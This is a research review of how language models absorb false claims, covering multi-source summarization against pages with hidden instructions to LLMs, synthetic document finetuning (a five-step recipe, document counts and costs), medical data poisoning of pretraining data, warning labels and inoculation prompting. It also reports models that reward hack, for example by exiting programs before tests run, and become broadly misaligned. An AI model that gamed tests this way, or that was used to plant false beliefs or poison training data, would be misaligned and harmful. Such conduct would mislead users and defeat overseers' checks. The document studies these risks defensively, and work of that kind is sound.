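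### Rewarding sources that agree

A search summary usually draws on several pages, so the others can help expose a false one. Ahdritz and Kleiman found that telling a model to ignore weak sources doesn't reliably keep them out. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes choosing the sources before the model writes the final summary. In its example, a tourist asks what to do in Paris. Three pages warn of severe weather, while two promote an outdoor amusement park and contain hidden instructions telling language models to highlight it.

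The method, called Truthful Text Summarization, first divides the pages at random into two groups. A model drafts a summary of one group and splits the draft into separate claims. It then records whether each page in the other group supports, contradicts or doesn't mention each claim. The groups then swap roles, so no page can influence the claims used to judge it. Each page is compared with every other page by the formula

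score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on different claims,

where agreement is the share of cases in which both pages support the claims or both contradict them. A page's final score is its average over all the other pages, and the model summarizes only the pages that score above a threshold.

The subtraction identifies pages that agree without providing information. Suppose half of the claims are true. Two accurate pages always agree about the same claim and agree about half the time on different claims, so their score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Counting votes would reward two pages that contradict everything, because they also always agree about the same claim. But they agree just as often about different claims, so their score after the subtraction is 1 − 1 = 0.

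The researchers tested the method on 2,399 questions with seven pages each. Five pages had the right answer, one contained a plausible falsehood and one contained hidden instructions. On questions that people had typed into Google, an ordinary summary gave the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 72.3% for the new method. On the other set of questions, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.1%. In a further test, four pages that contradicted every claim scored close to zero. The method cost about seven cents per question, which is a lot for a search engine, and the researchers suggest running it on only some queries.

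These gains are large, but the pages in the main tests were all written by a model, and most were accurate. The theory also assumes that errors on different pages are independent and that pages are informative on average. Copied hoaxes violate the first assumption. Suppose three sites carry the Cwmbran roundabout story and a fourth carries a correction that disagrees with them on every claim, with each page supporting half of the claims. Each copy scores 0.5 against each of the other two copies and −0.5 against the correction, an average of about 0.17. The correction scores −0.5 against all three. With the researchers' threshold of 0.06, the summary would include the three copies of the hoax and leave out the correction.

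The risk of losing visibility for inaccuracy influences only people who want to appear in the summary. It could discourage a hotel from exaggerating, but it gives a satirist no reason to change anything, since an article in *The Beaverton* isn't written to be quoted in a search answer.

The method has almost nothing to compare in a data void, such as the question about eating rocks. In March 2024, agreement between Osmanovic Thunström's two blog posts about bixonimania would have counted in their favour. In such cases the model would have to judge the claim against its general knowledge and tell the reader how little it had found.

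## Does training on false documents make a model believe them?

Experiments show that training on false documents can lead a model to treat many kinds of false claim as true. But the experiments used thousands of documents for each claim, and few hoaxes get that much coverage. A model given a false page in its context can compare it with what it learned in training, but training on the page may change the knowledge needed for that comparison.

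### How synthetic document finetuning works

Most of the evidence comes from AI safety researchers, who have their own reasons for planting false claims. One is to convince a model that nobody is testing it, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. The usual method is synthetic document finetuning, which means finetuning a model on many machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues did this in five steps:

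1. They prepared a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, including background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then thought of specific documents of each type and wrote them.
3. A model criticised and revised each document.
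4. The researchers put a short tag in front of each document and added an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. They finetuned a chat model on the mixture by having it predict the next token, as in pretraining.

One claim was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices that follow the Fibonacci sequence. The description credited the discovery to an invented researcher, Dr Elena Marconi, and supported it with an invented analysis of 14 million trades and an invented series of brain scans. Documents based on this description differed from fabricated science only in their purpose.

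The tag and the web pages keep the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations, as finetuned models tended to do without them. For example, a model trained on false trial results for Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, included them in its advice on a novel about a pharmaceutical salesperson. The researchers didn't train the model to predict the tag, so it could come to raise the claim mainly when the tag was present, while still learning the documents' content.

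In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. For each claim, they used 40,000 false documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in all, which cost $16 to $80 to generate, depending on the model that wrote them. They compared this method with two others: a persuasive prompt, the best of 20 that Claude had written for each claim, and AlphaEdit, a technique that directly alters the parameters linking a subject to a fact.

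### Three tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues use the term belief depth for how fully a model shows the three signs of belief: use in related tasks, resistance to challenge and internal representation.

To test whether the model would use a false claim, the researchers set tasks in which the claim mattered but the question didn't mention it. For the claim about baking cakes at 450°F, they asked the model to estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The answer depends on how long ovens last, which depends on how hot they run. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fit the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out answers that didn't clearly fit either.

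The finetuned models used most of the claims in such tasks. One that had learned a false law of gravity changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. When asked to fix a trading program, the model trained on the Fibonacci claim proposed building the supposed effect into the code and cited "Dr. Elena Marconi's 2018 research" as the basis. A user would have no link to check, because the citation came from the model's parameters. The claims also carried over into Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the documents were in English.

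Models given the persuasive prompt did about as well on these tasks, so a model's use of a claim doesn't by itself show that it believes the claim rather than following the prompt. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often changing one consequence of a claim and leaving the others unchanged.

The finetuned models responded to the challenges differently from the prompted ones. In one challenge, the researchers told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the claim. In a third, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. The prompted models often gave in, while the finetuned ones sometimes tried to persuade their opponent by citing details from the invented background. A model that the researchers had told to pretend a claim was true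 also did well on open questions, but it did poorly once they told it to scrutinise its answers.

Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason in writing before it answers, and found that longer reasoning hardly helped it reject them. Even when pushed to reason for up to about 1,200 tokens, the model reversed its position partway through in no more than 10% of cases. In one example, it recalled that 350°F is the common advice for cakes but still settled on 450°F. The researchers suggest that companies don't currently train reasoning models to question their firmly held beliefs, though that could change.

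Slocum and colleagues tested internal representation with probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers inside a model as it processes a statement and predict whether the statement is true. Probes trained on ordinary facts classed most of the planted claims as true and the facts those claims had replaced as false. But the probes gave the same result for prompted models, so the researchers devised a harder test. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, trained probes specifically to separate false statements from true ones, and tested each probe on a claim it hadn't seen.

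The table gives the results for finetuning by grade of plausibility.

| Grade | Example of a false claim | Used in related tasks? | Kept under challenge? | Detected by the harder probes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Yes | Mostly | Two of five |
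| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Less consistently | Often not | Yes |

The last row shows that a model can apply a planted belief inconsistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

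The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because the real events in that grade were surprising. The false versions said these events never happened, which the model treated as likely even before finetuning. The scores on open questions about these events also cover only the answers given, and the original model declined to answer half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for the finetuned one.

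A probe's ability to detect a false claim is weak evidence that the model "really knows" the claim is false. The synthetic documents used words that express surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up on such quirks. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) instead measured how strongly words like "false" and "wrong" surfaced in a model's middle layers while it generated text about a claim. In Qwen3-8B finetuned on 10,000 documents about one false claim, such words were prominent for other false claims but not for the one it had trained on.

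Their experiments also show why it matters to users whether a model gets a false claim from its prompt or from finetuning. When the original Qwen3-8B went along with a false claim in its prompt, it almost always said that the claim came from the prompt, so the reader at least learned that there was a source to doubt. The finetuned model asserted the claim as its own knowledge.

### A belief that passes the tests and still fails

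Even a model that does well on all these tests may not have changed as much as it seems. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied what happens when training continues. They focused on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by cheating, for example by making a program exit before its tests can run. Earlier research had found that models that learn to cheat this way can become broadly misaligned and behave harmfully in situations unrelated to programming.

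Jose and Stastny generated about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. After training on these documents, Llama 3.3 70B described reward hacking favourably, maintained that position in debate and described its own cheating as acceptable. The researchers then trained it on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating. If the model had firmly linked cheating with good behaviour, learning to cheat should have done little further harm.

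Across the training runs, models that had read the documents scored higher on a scale of misalignment (0.37 to 0.55) than models that hadn't (0.25 to 0.36). A short instruction in the training prompt saying that cheating was fine in this case prevented the wider harm, as did training on problems that couldn't be cheated.

In a second experiment, the documents linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model had not previously associated with it. Models that then learned to cheat did adopt those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association more predictably than they can break an old one, and that the usual tests don't reveal the difference. Whether cheating is acceptable is a value judgement, so the result may not carry over to factual claims such as oven temperatures. It is still a good reason to treat belief depth only as a measure of behaviour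 under certain tests. It also suggests that an invented disease, which has no existing associations to break, could be easier to plant firmly than a false claim about a familiar disease.

### What made a claim take hold

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. Models typically began to favour the false claim between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000 documents, their answers to direct questions largely reflected the more plausible claims, while more text continued to strengthen the effect for claims that contradicted basic knowledge.

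When the total amount of training stayed the same, repeating a smaller set of documents worked nearly as well as using all different ones for plausible claims, but not for implausible ones. For one implausible claim, belief fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 once each.

How plausible the model found a claim before finetuning predicted much of its belief in the claim afterward. The researchers gave the original model multiple-choice questions about each claim and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. On most of the tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in belief among the 24 claims after finetuning (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted belief less well, so a model evidently has expectations about a claim that it doesn't report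 accurately.

Finetuning also became much more effective after the researchers removed contradictions from the documents and stated the claim more directly. In the original set, some documents were vague about the claim, contradicted the background description or still had "[Name Here]" where a name should have been. Making the documents more realistic had little effect.

Slocum and colleagues tested the effect of variety by comparing sets of 40,000 texts that ranged from paraphrases of a single description to documents based on many different ideas. Models trained on paraphrases answered direct questions about the false claim almost as well as the others, but were much worse at applying it in related tasks. If the same holds for web text, a model trained on a hoax that forty sites have copied may learn to repeat the hoax but not to reason from it.

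In tests of six false claims on models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the larger models believed the claims as much as the smaller ones or more. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also believed them very strongly. The researchers had to train it on invented conversations because OpenAI's service doesn't accept plain documents. Teaching Llama about synthetic document finetuning in advance, by training it on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post describing the technique, didn't help prevent false beliefs. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

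### Does a trustworthy source make a false claim more convincing?

Slocum and colleagues tested whether models, like people, are more likely to believe a claim from a prestigious source. They rewrote their documents in four ways. The models believed the claims equally whether the documents attributed them to real, well-known people and institutions, to believable fictional ones, or to nobody in particular. The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday words, which lowered belief somewhat on certain tests. But these documents were also more generic, so the cause could be something other than a loss of authority.

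Before finetuning, Llama rated the documents on most subjects as obviously machine-written when asked, but training on them still changed its answers. Even a statement at the top of a document that it was false did little to reduce this effect when the claims were plausible.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave famous people random aliases and finetuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions about them. For example, the model was trained to answer "Queen" when asked what "xyz" did. Separate lines of text linked each alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each line began with one of two tags, both meaningless strings of letters. The first tag appeared only on correct lines and the second only on incorrect ones.

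In a second stage, the model saw only new lines about new aliases, with no questions about them. All of these lines were correct. When later tested on the new aliases, the model did better on those whose lines carried the reliable tag. It had learned in the first stage which tag to rely on, and it applied this in the second stage although nothing there rewarded it for doing so. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning.

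The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions. It disappeared when each tag was right only half the time in the first stage, and grew as the tags became more informative. It also grew with model size and first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters. For reasons that remain unexplained, the model was best at naming the person behind an alias on lines with a third tag it had never seen, better even than on lines with the reliable tag.

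The two findings are compatible if models respond to a source's track record and not to its prestige. In the experiment with aliases, the tag perfectly predicted whether a line agreed with the rest of the training text. A university's name is a much weaker predictor, because careful journalism, advertisements and hoaxes all mention universities. Web addresses may predict agreement better than university names but less well than the tags, and Gao and colleagues found that putting them in front of documents changed a model's answers.

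The amount of text may also be part of the explanation. The model with the aliases got only one line about each new alias, so a slight preference for one source could show. After 40,000 documents that all agree, belief may be close to its maximum regardless of which sources they cite. Nobody seems to have repeated the credibility test with a few hundred documents, or with documents that contradict each other, where a source's reputation could have a larger effect.

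A model that learns from sources' track records can still treat an unreliable source as reliable, because what counts is whether the source agrees with other training text, not whether that text is true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make each other appear reliable in this way.

### Medical falsehoods in pretraining data

Synthetic document finetuning changes a finished model, whereas a hoax on the web would normally reach a model during pretraining. The best-known pretraining experiment is by Alber and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, January 2025). AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary, describes it as a simulated attack on a popular training dataset.

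According to the technology site TechSpot, researchers used the Pile, an open collection of text, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They had GPT-3.5 write convincing misinformation and used it to replace either 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to produce misinformation about the targeted topics, and they also produced more harmful content about other medical subjects.

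The researchers then lowered the amount of misinformation to 0.001% of the training data. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review, specifies that this is a share of all training tokens. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, puts the amount at one million of 100 billion tokens, or 2,000 articles.

TechSpot reports that over 7% of the resulting model's answers contained incorrect information, while *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions of adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%. The two figures may describe different models or different measures. The 7% figure is hard to interpret alone because a model trained on the unaltered Pile would also get some answers wrong. Either way, the headline on Tangermann's article, that the whole model "becomes compromised",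 is too strong for an effect of this size.

The altered models did as well as the others on five standard medical tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the effect. TechSpot adds that neither better prompts nor further training on instructions repaired the models. Sutradhar and Roger found another side effect when they asked models whether 24 real things and 24 fictional ones, including Hogwarts and an invented river, were real. Finetuning on a single false claim made the models worse at telling them apart but hardly changed their scores on three general benchmarks.

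Alber and colleagues detected false answers by comparing the medical terms in each answer with a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and other concepts. The method flagged 91.9% of the harmful answers, but about one in five of its flags was wrong.

The 0.001% dose of false articles was concentrated on a few subjects. The Pile contains about 14 million references to the 60 topics, or roughly 233,000 per topic. If all 2,000 articles had concerned one topic, they would have made up nearly 1% of the training material on it. The articles were also written to deceive. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, describes one example, a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

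This table compares the doses. It assumes 500 tokens per document for the attack on Llama 2. Alber and colleagues projected that this attack would cost under $100 but did not carry it out.

| Training | False documents | False tokens | Share of the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues, where belief typically emerges | 2,000 to 10,000 | 1 to 5 million | About half of the documents |
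| Slocum and colleagues, main experiments | 40,000 | 20 million | About half of the documents |
| *Nature Medicine*, lowest dose | 2,000 | 1 million | 0.001% |
| Projected attack on Llama 2 70B | 40,000 | 20 million | 0.001% |

The absolute amounts of false text are very similar, but the outcomes differ. At the lowest dose, the medical study found a modest rise in false or harmful answers, and the published accounts include no test of whether the models would defend those answers or apply them to other tasks. Slocum and colleagues found that their models used and defended false claims. The text around the false documents probably explains much of this difference, since the medical models were also trained on a great deal of accurate medical text.

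### From planted claims to real jokes and hoaxes

None of these researchers trained a model on real satire or on a hoax that had spread on its own. The nearest comparison is the invented disease bixonimania, which appeared in two blog posts, two preprints and a sentence in a clinical paper before the press reported on it. Planted claims typically began to take hold only at about 400 times that many documents. If the five texts came to 10,000 tokens, they would make up less than 0.0000001% of a dataset the size of FineWeb.

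Such a small amount of text can still affect what a model writes, as the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" did with GPT-3. But a pretrained model might well complete "bixonimania is" with something about eyelids and blue light, yet never mention the disease when a patient describes sore eyes.

The order of training may also matter. Slocum and colleagues finetuned a finished model and tested it straight afterwards, with no further training that might weaken the claim's effect. When a joke appears in the middle of pretraining, the model is still to be trained on trillions of other tokens, and then to be a helpful assistant.

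It is also hard to keep a real hoax consistent. The synthetic documents all followed one description, and the ordinary web pages mixed in with them would rarely have mentioned its subject. Real hoaxes attract corrections and mockery, and most of what they contradict is written down elsewhere. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, came closer to these conditions by continuing a model's pretraining on pairs of true and false claims in varying proportions. When 50% to 100% of the material was false, over 55% of the answers flipped from the correct claim to the false one. They call this proportion moderate, but few jokes make up half of the web's text on a subject. Adjusting the model's internal activations also partly undid the change, so some of the original knowledge had survived.

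Accurate text elsewhere in the training data does not fully protect a model from believing false documents. Llama's training data presumably included accurate accounts of Roman concrete before Slocum and colleagues finetuned it to believe the false claim about methane. Their finetuning documents were recent, plentiful and unanimous, and few satirists could produce text like that. *The Beaverton*, for example, published one article about Cape Breton's time zone, and most later pages about it, including Daily Hive's, report that it was a joke.

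A hoax in a data void is the most likely exception. Nothing contradicts it, and like an event after the end of the training data, it doesn't have to displace anything the model has learned. Slocum and colleagues never used fewer than 500 documents, so it is an open question how few would make a model believe a plausible claim that no other page mentions.

Organised propaganda is probably the existing kind of false text that comes closest to the experimental conditions. Propagandists can publish the same story on many sites, in many forms and in a sober style, before anyone rebuts it. Sham papers are also sober and numerous, but a paper mill has little reason to make thousands of them support the same finding.

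## Does marking a document as false prevent the belief?

In finetuning experiments, a model usually came to believe a plausible claim even when every document about it began with a warning. This is a problem for developers who want to label false text instead of deleting it. Much of that text already has a label, since satirical sites publish disclaimers, journals attach notices to retracted papers, and fact-checkers repeat a claim in order to deny it. If models learned from these labels, developers would mainly have to keep them when preparing the data.

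Models can repeat discredited research. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes a case where a small version of Olmo 3 answered confidently without properly accounting for later corrections or retractions. This one example doesn't show whether the correction or retraction notices were missing from the training data or were included but failed to correct the answer.

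### Warnings at the top of a document

Slocum and colleagues repeated their finetuning with a warning on every document. The simplest warning was one sentence saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models "believe something false". A longer one also summarised the invented story and identified the untrue parts, much as a fact-check does. Another was deliberately conspicuous, calling the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

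The researchers also trained models on invented chats, with a warning at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Finally, they summarised the false story and told the model to pretend it was true. In the chats, this instruction was in the system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. They removed the instruction before testing the model.

| Added to the training text | Format | Effect on belief in the most implausible claims | Effect on belief in other claims |
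|---|---|---|---|
| General warning | Documents | Weakened | Little or none |
| Warning that lists the false parts | Documents | Weakened | Little or none |
| "Makebelievistan" warning | Documents | Weakened | Little or none |
| General warning | Chats | Weakened | None |
| Instruction to pretend | Documents | Prevented | Weakened on some tests |
| Instruction to pretend | Chats | Prevented | Prevented |

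The warnings failed even though the model could understand them. When the researchers asked it whether the documents were trustworthy, it easily found the warning and recognised that the text was false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model either doesn't use this ability during training or uses it and learns the claim anyway.

Finetuning on false documents can also make a model worse at recognizing them. When the training documents had no warnings, the finetuned models rated documents about the false claim they had been taught as more realistic than the original model did. For some plausible claims, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. A developer therefore can't rely on a finished model to pick out the false documents in its training data.

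Penman (2026) got a similar result with Qwen3-8B in *Epistemic Goggles*, using strongly worded warnings before and after each document. One set of about 10,000 documents claimed that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. By the end of training, the model treated this claim as false in only 22% of its answers, with or without the warnings. Across four sets of documents with warnings, it treated the claims as false in about 9% of its answers on average.

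In these experiments, the body of each document still asserted the claim. A real fact-check disputes the claim throughout, so it may be better at preventing the belief than a false article with a warning attached.

### Why might pretending work?

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend leads the model to learn the text as a role. Finetuning then mostly changes whatever the model uses for role-play and leaves its ordinary truthful answers alone. A warning gives the model no role to adopt, so the training changes its ordinary answers. The researchers consider this explanation likely but didn't test it directly.

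Neither the chat format nor the instruction can explain the result alone. Chats with only a warning still instilled belief in the more plausible claims, and the instruction worked only partly in documents. The combination may matter because developers train chat models to follow system prompts, whereas an instruction at the top of an article is more text to predict.

Alternatively, the model may not have learned the claim at all. The system prompt contained the false story, so the model could predict much of each chat by copying from it. Training changes a model only to the extent that its predictions are wrong, so copying would have left little to learn. But the documents with the instruction to pretend also began with a summary, and the model still came to believe the claim to some extent. Copying is therefore probably not the whole explanation, unless the model copies much more readily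 from a system prompt than from a summary.

Research on a related technique gives some support to both explanations. Two 2025 papers from different teams, both titled *Inoculation Prompting*, study asking for bad behaviour during training so that the model behaves better afterwards. One reports that an instruction tends to work better if it already produces the bad behaviour in the original model, as one would expect if the instruction leaves the model less to learn.

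The other *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code under a system prompt calling them malicious and evil. They rarely misbehaved without such a prompt, but "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and "You write insecure code" did so to some degree. The models had learned the behaviour and tied it to a cue, which is closer to learning a role.

A similar test could separate the two explanations for false claims. Researchers could take a model trained on the pretend chats about Fibonacci trading and ask it to play someone who believes in the effect, without including the false story in the prompt. If the model named Dr Elena Marconi, the invented discoverer, it must have learned the story as part of a role, because it would be very unlikely to produce that name by chance. If it made up a different researcher, it probably never learned the story.

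Probes of a model's internal activity could provide further evidence. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on false versions of 12 recent events. They produced one set of training data with an instruction to assert the false version and never admit it was false, and another with a coherent description of a world in which it was true. They removed the instructions from both sets before finetuning. All the resulting models asserted the false version, but their probe scores differed. Most models trained on data produced with the coherent description represented the false version as more true than the real one, while those trained on data produced with the instruction to assert it tended to keep more of their belief in the real event.

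Models can therefore give the same answer while their internal states differ. If the role explanation is right, a model trained on the pretend chats should state the false claim when told to pretend, but a probe should still rank the true claim above the false one. Probes can also respond to quirks of the training text, so this result would need careful interpretation.

*Knowingly Wrong* also gives a reason not to train a model on false answers after deleting the instruction that explains them. The more a model still represented the real event as true, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions.

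### Reading a warning and learning from one

A model that reads a labelled document in its context has both the label and the claim available when it answers. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested 13 models on conflicting claims from invented sources of different types, such as governments and newspapers. The type of source significantly affected which claim a model chose, and the order of preference was highly consistent. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that attributing a claim to prestigious institutions in training made no difference.

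However, models don't use every label they read. According to *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026), models took account of dates on retrieved text without prompting but used confidence scores only 14% of the time. Telling them to use the scores raised this to 70%. A product that retrieves satire should therefore supply a "satire" label and tell the model what to do with it.

To prevent the belief during training, a label has to change what the model learns from the sentences that follow it. Suppose the parody claiming that the left-handed teaspoon was invented in Denmark now has the word "satire" at the top, and nine sincere pages say Sweden. A model that ignores the label can't get its average loss below 0.33, but one that predicts "Denmark" after the label and "Sweden" elsewhere can get it almost to zero. Training therefore rewards the model for using the label.

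If the parody is the only page on the subject, the model can get the same near-zero loss by predicting "Denmark" everywhere. The label no longer improves the predictions, so the loss doesn't favour learning "Denmark, but only in satire" over learning "Denmark". Labels should therefore help least in a data void.

The finetuning experiments were close to this worst case, because almost nothing in the training mixture contradicted the planted claims. Qwen3-8B had presumably learned during pretraining who really won the 100 metres, but forgetting this would have raised its loss on few if any of the finetuning documents. A labelled joke might do less damage than these results suggest if many sincere pages cover the same subject, although nobody has tested this.

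The position of a label matters too. A correction at the foot of an April Fools' story comes too late to affect the loss on the story. In Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments with tags and aliases, the model favored the reliable tag less, or not at all, when the tag came at the end of the line.

Penman tried two ways of making a model learn what it would have understood from reading the documents. In the simpler one, called in-context distillation, a copy of the model is told that the documents are fiction and answers questions about them. The model being trained learns to match those answers while it also trains on the documents. The trained model then treated the Sheeran claim as false in at least 90% of its answers. However, the method needs a new set of questions and answers for each subject.

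The other method, Goggles, avoids this by changing the gradient, the adjustments that training makes to a model's parameters. Penman trained small networks to edit these adjustments so that the model would learn a document's content as fiction. The networks then worked on documents they had not been trained on, with no warnings in the text. Across the four sets, the model treated between 76% and 94% of the false content as false, and its scores on two general tests did not fall.

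Goggles has been tested only on small sets of parameters added to one 8-billion-parameter model, and it stops working if the later training uses smaller steps. Someone also has to decide which documents to apply it to, which would be easy for a list of retracted papers but much harder for a satirical article that another site has copied.

### Source labels in pretraining

Developers have more reason to care about labels in pretraining, where most web text enters a model. Several teams have added labels there, mainly to make training more efficient. Gao and colleagues, who put web addresses in front of documents, got the same average score on ten tests when they replaced each address with a random string, so the benefit evidently came from grouping documents by source. That is mildly encouraging for satire, because a model could learn that articles from *The Beaverton* belong together without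 any information about what the site is.

One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, asks about common misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5% with web addresses, but the researchers trained each model only once, and a model trained without addresses on 50% more text reached 37.8%. The test also doesn't check whether a model believes a false claim from a particular labelled page.

Other studies address the question less directly. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses let a model match normal training with 40% less text, while scores for educational quality made no noticeable difference. *MAPLE* (2026) reports that keeping source information in pretraining brings a modest benefit beyond supplying it when the model answers, but it tested news from different places, where several answers can be correct. But in experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata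 Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt.

The tests that come closest to testing truth labels used finetuning, such as Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with reliable and unreliable tags. In a smaller version, they replaced the tags with "is" and "is not". Questions about whom an alias referred to showed that the model had learned the "is" lines better than the "is not" lines, but questions about details such as the country where the person lived showed no such advantage, so even an explicit "not" had only a partial effect.

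In the standard version of the experiment, probes could not recover which tag had accompanied an alias. The tag apparently changed how much the model learned from the line but was not stored with that information. A model trained this way might know less about a hoax but still be unable to warn a user that it was one.

Sutradhar and Roger taught a model what a tag meant by finetuning it on documents about many false facts, with each document's fact in a special tag at the top. On some tests, the model then treated new facts in the tag almost as if it had trained on them, and the effect was stronger when training had included more facts. A model might also need examples covering many claims to learn a tag that means "false", but the experiments with warnings planted only one claim at a time.

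Labels may also work better in pretraining than finetuning experiments suggest. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that finetuning the chat model Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents made it treat unrelated fictional things as real. The probability it assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. When they instead trained the pretrained version and transferred the changes to the chat model, the probability was 25%. A warning is useful only if the model keeps fiction and reality apart, and finetuning a chat model directly seems to damage that ability. However, the masked tag that Slocum and colleagues used removes much of this damage, so the damage probably doesn't explain why their warnings failed.

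### Labels for satire and retracted papers

None of these experiments measured belief after training a model on labelled satire or on papers with genuine retraction notices. Slocum et al. and Penman used machine-written documents, mostly in a sober style. Real satire usually exaggerates throughout, which might influence learning more than a disclaimer at the top, though deadpan articles exaggerate little.

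Naming a satirical publisher may prevent belief better than stating that the text is false. In informal finetuning experiments described on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that models mostly ignored a flat denial, but believed a claim significantly less when the document was attributed to a known fiction author or when a credible expert called it false. The suggested reason is that such framings resemble text already seen in training. This is one person's preliminary work, but keeping "*The Onion*" at the top of an article takes almost no effort.

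Deleting retracted papers from the training data is safer than relying on a notice, particularly since their claims are often plausible and technical. Deletion won't remove later papers that cite the findings without mentioning the retraction. A chatbot could still discuss a retracted paper by retrieving it together with its notice.

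## What happens to the model's decisions and confidence?

Directly asking a model about a false claim it may have learned may not predict what it does in a task that depends on the fact. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on false statements and compared their direct answers with decisions that relied on the same facts. They also trained matching models on equal numbers of true statements to separate the effect of the falsehoods from that of extra training.

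### A guessing game about capitals

The false statements were sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin". In the direct test, the researchers gave a model the beginning of a sentence about a country's capital and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the true city or the false one.

The game uses a board of eight cards, each with a capital city and a seven-digit code of 0s and 1s. The cities are the true capital, the false one and six others. The model doesn't see the board. It answers seven yes-or-no questions, one for each digit, about whether the country's capital is among the four cities whose cards have a 1 in that position. Counting each yes as 1 and each no as 0 turns the answers into a code. A fixed rule then picks the card with the closest code, so the pick can change only if the model's answers change.

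The codes allow for one mistake because any two of them differ in four places. If the model gets one question wrong, its answers differ from the true capital's code in one place and from every other card's code in at least three, so the rule still picks the true capital. The false capital can outscore the true one outright only if the model's answers match the false capital's code on at least three of the four questions where the two codes differ. If the answers match each code on two, their strength breaks the tie.

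The table shows five of the eight models, after training on 1,000 statements per country.

| Model | False capital wins direct test | False capital picked in game: true training | False capital picked in game: false training | Game accuracy: true training | Game accuracy: false training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% | 21.3% | 56.5% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% | 2.8% | 95.8% | 88.4% |
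| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% | 13.4% | 88.1% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% | 2.7% | 99.4% | 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 84.2% | 78.9% |

Across all eight models, the false capital won 95.8% to 100% of the direct comparisons. In the game, false training raised the false capital's share of picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with true training.

The allowance for mistakes doesn't explain this gap. In the smallest model, the answer to a single question that separated the two capitals favoured the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% after training on true statements. A more likely explanation is that the training statements followed a few fixed sentence patterns, which resemble the direct test more than the game. Slocum and colleagues similarly found that models trained on paraphrases could repeat a false claim but were poor at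 applying it. The direct test also compares only two cities, so a model that scores 100% might not always name the false capital when answering freely.

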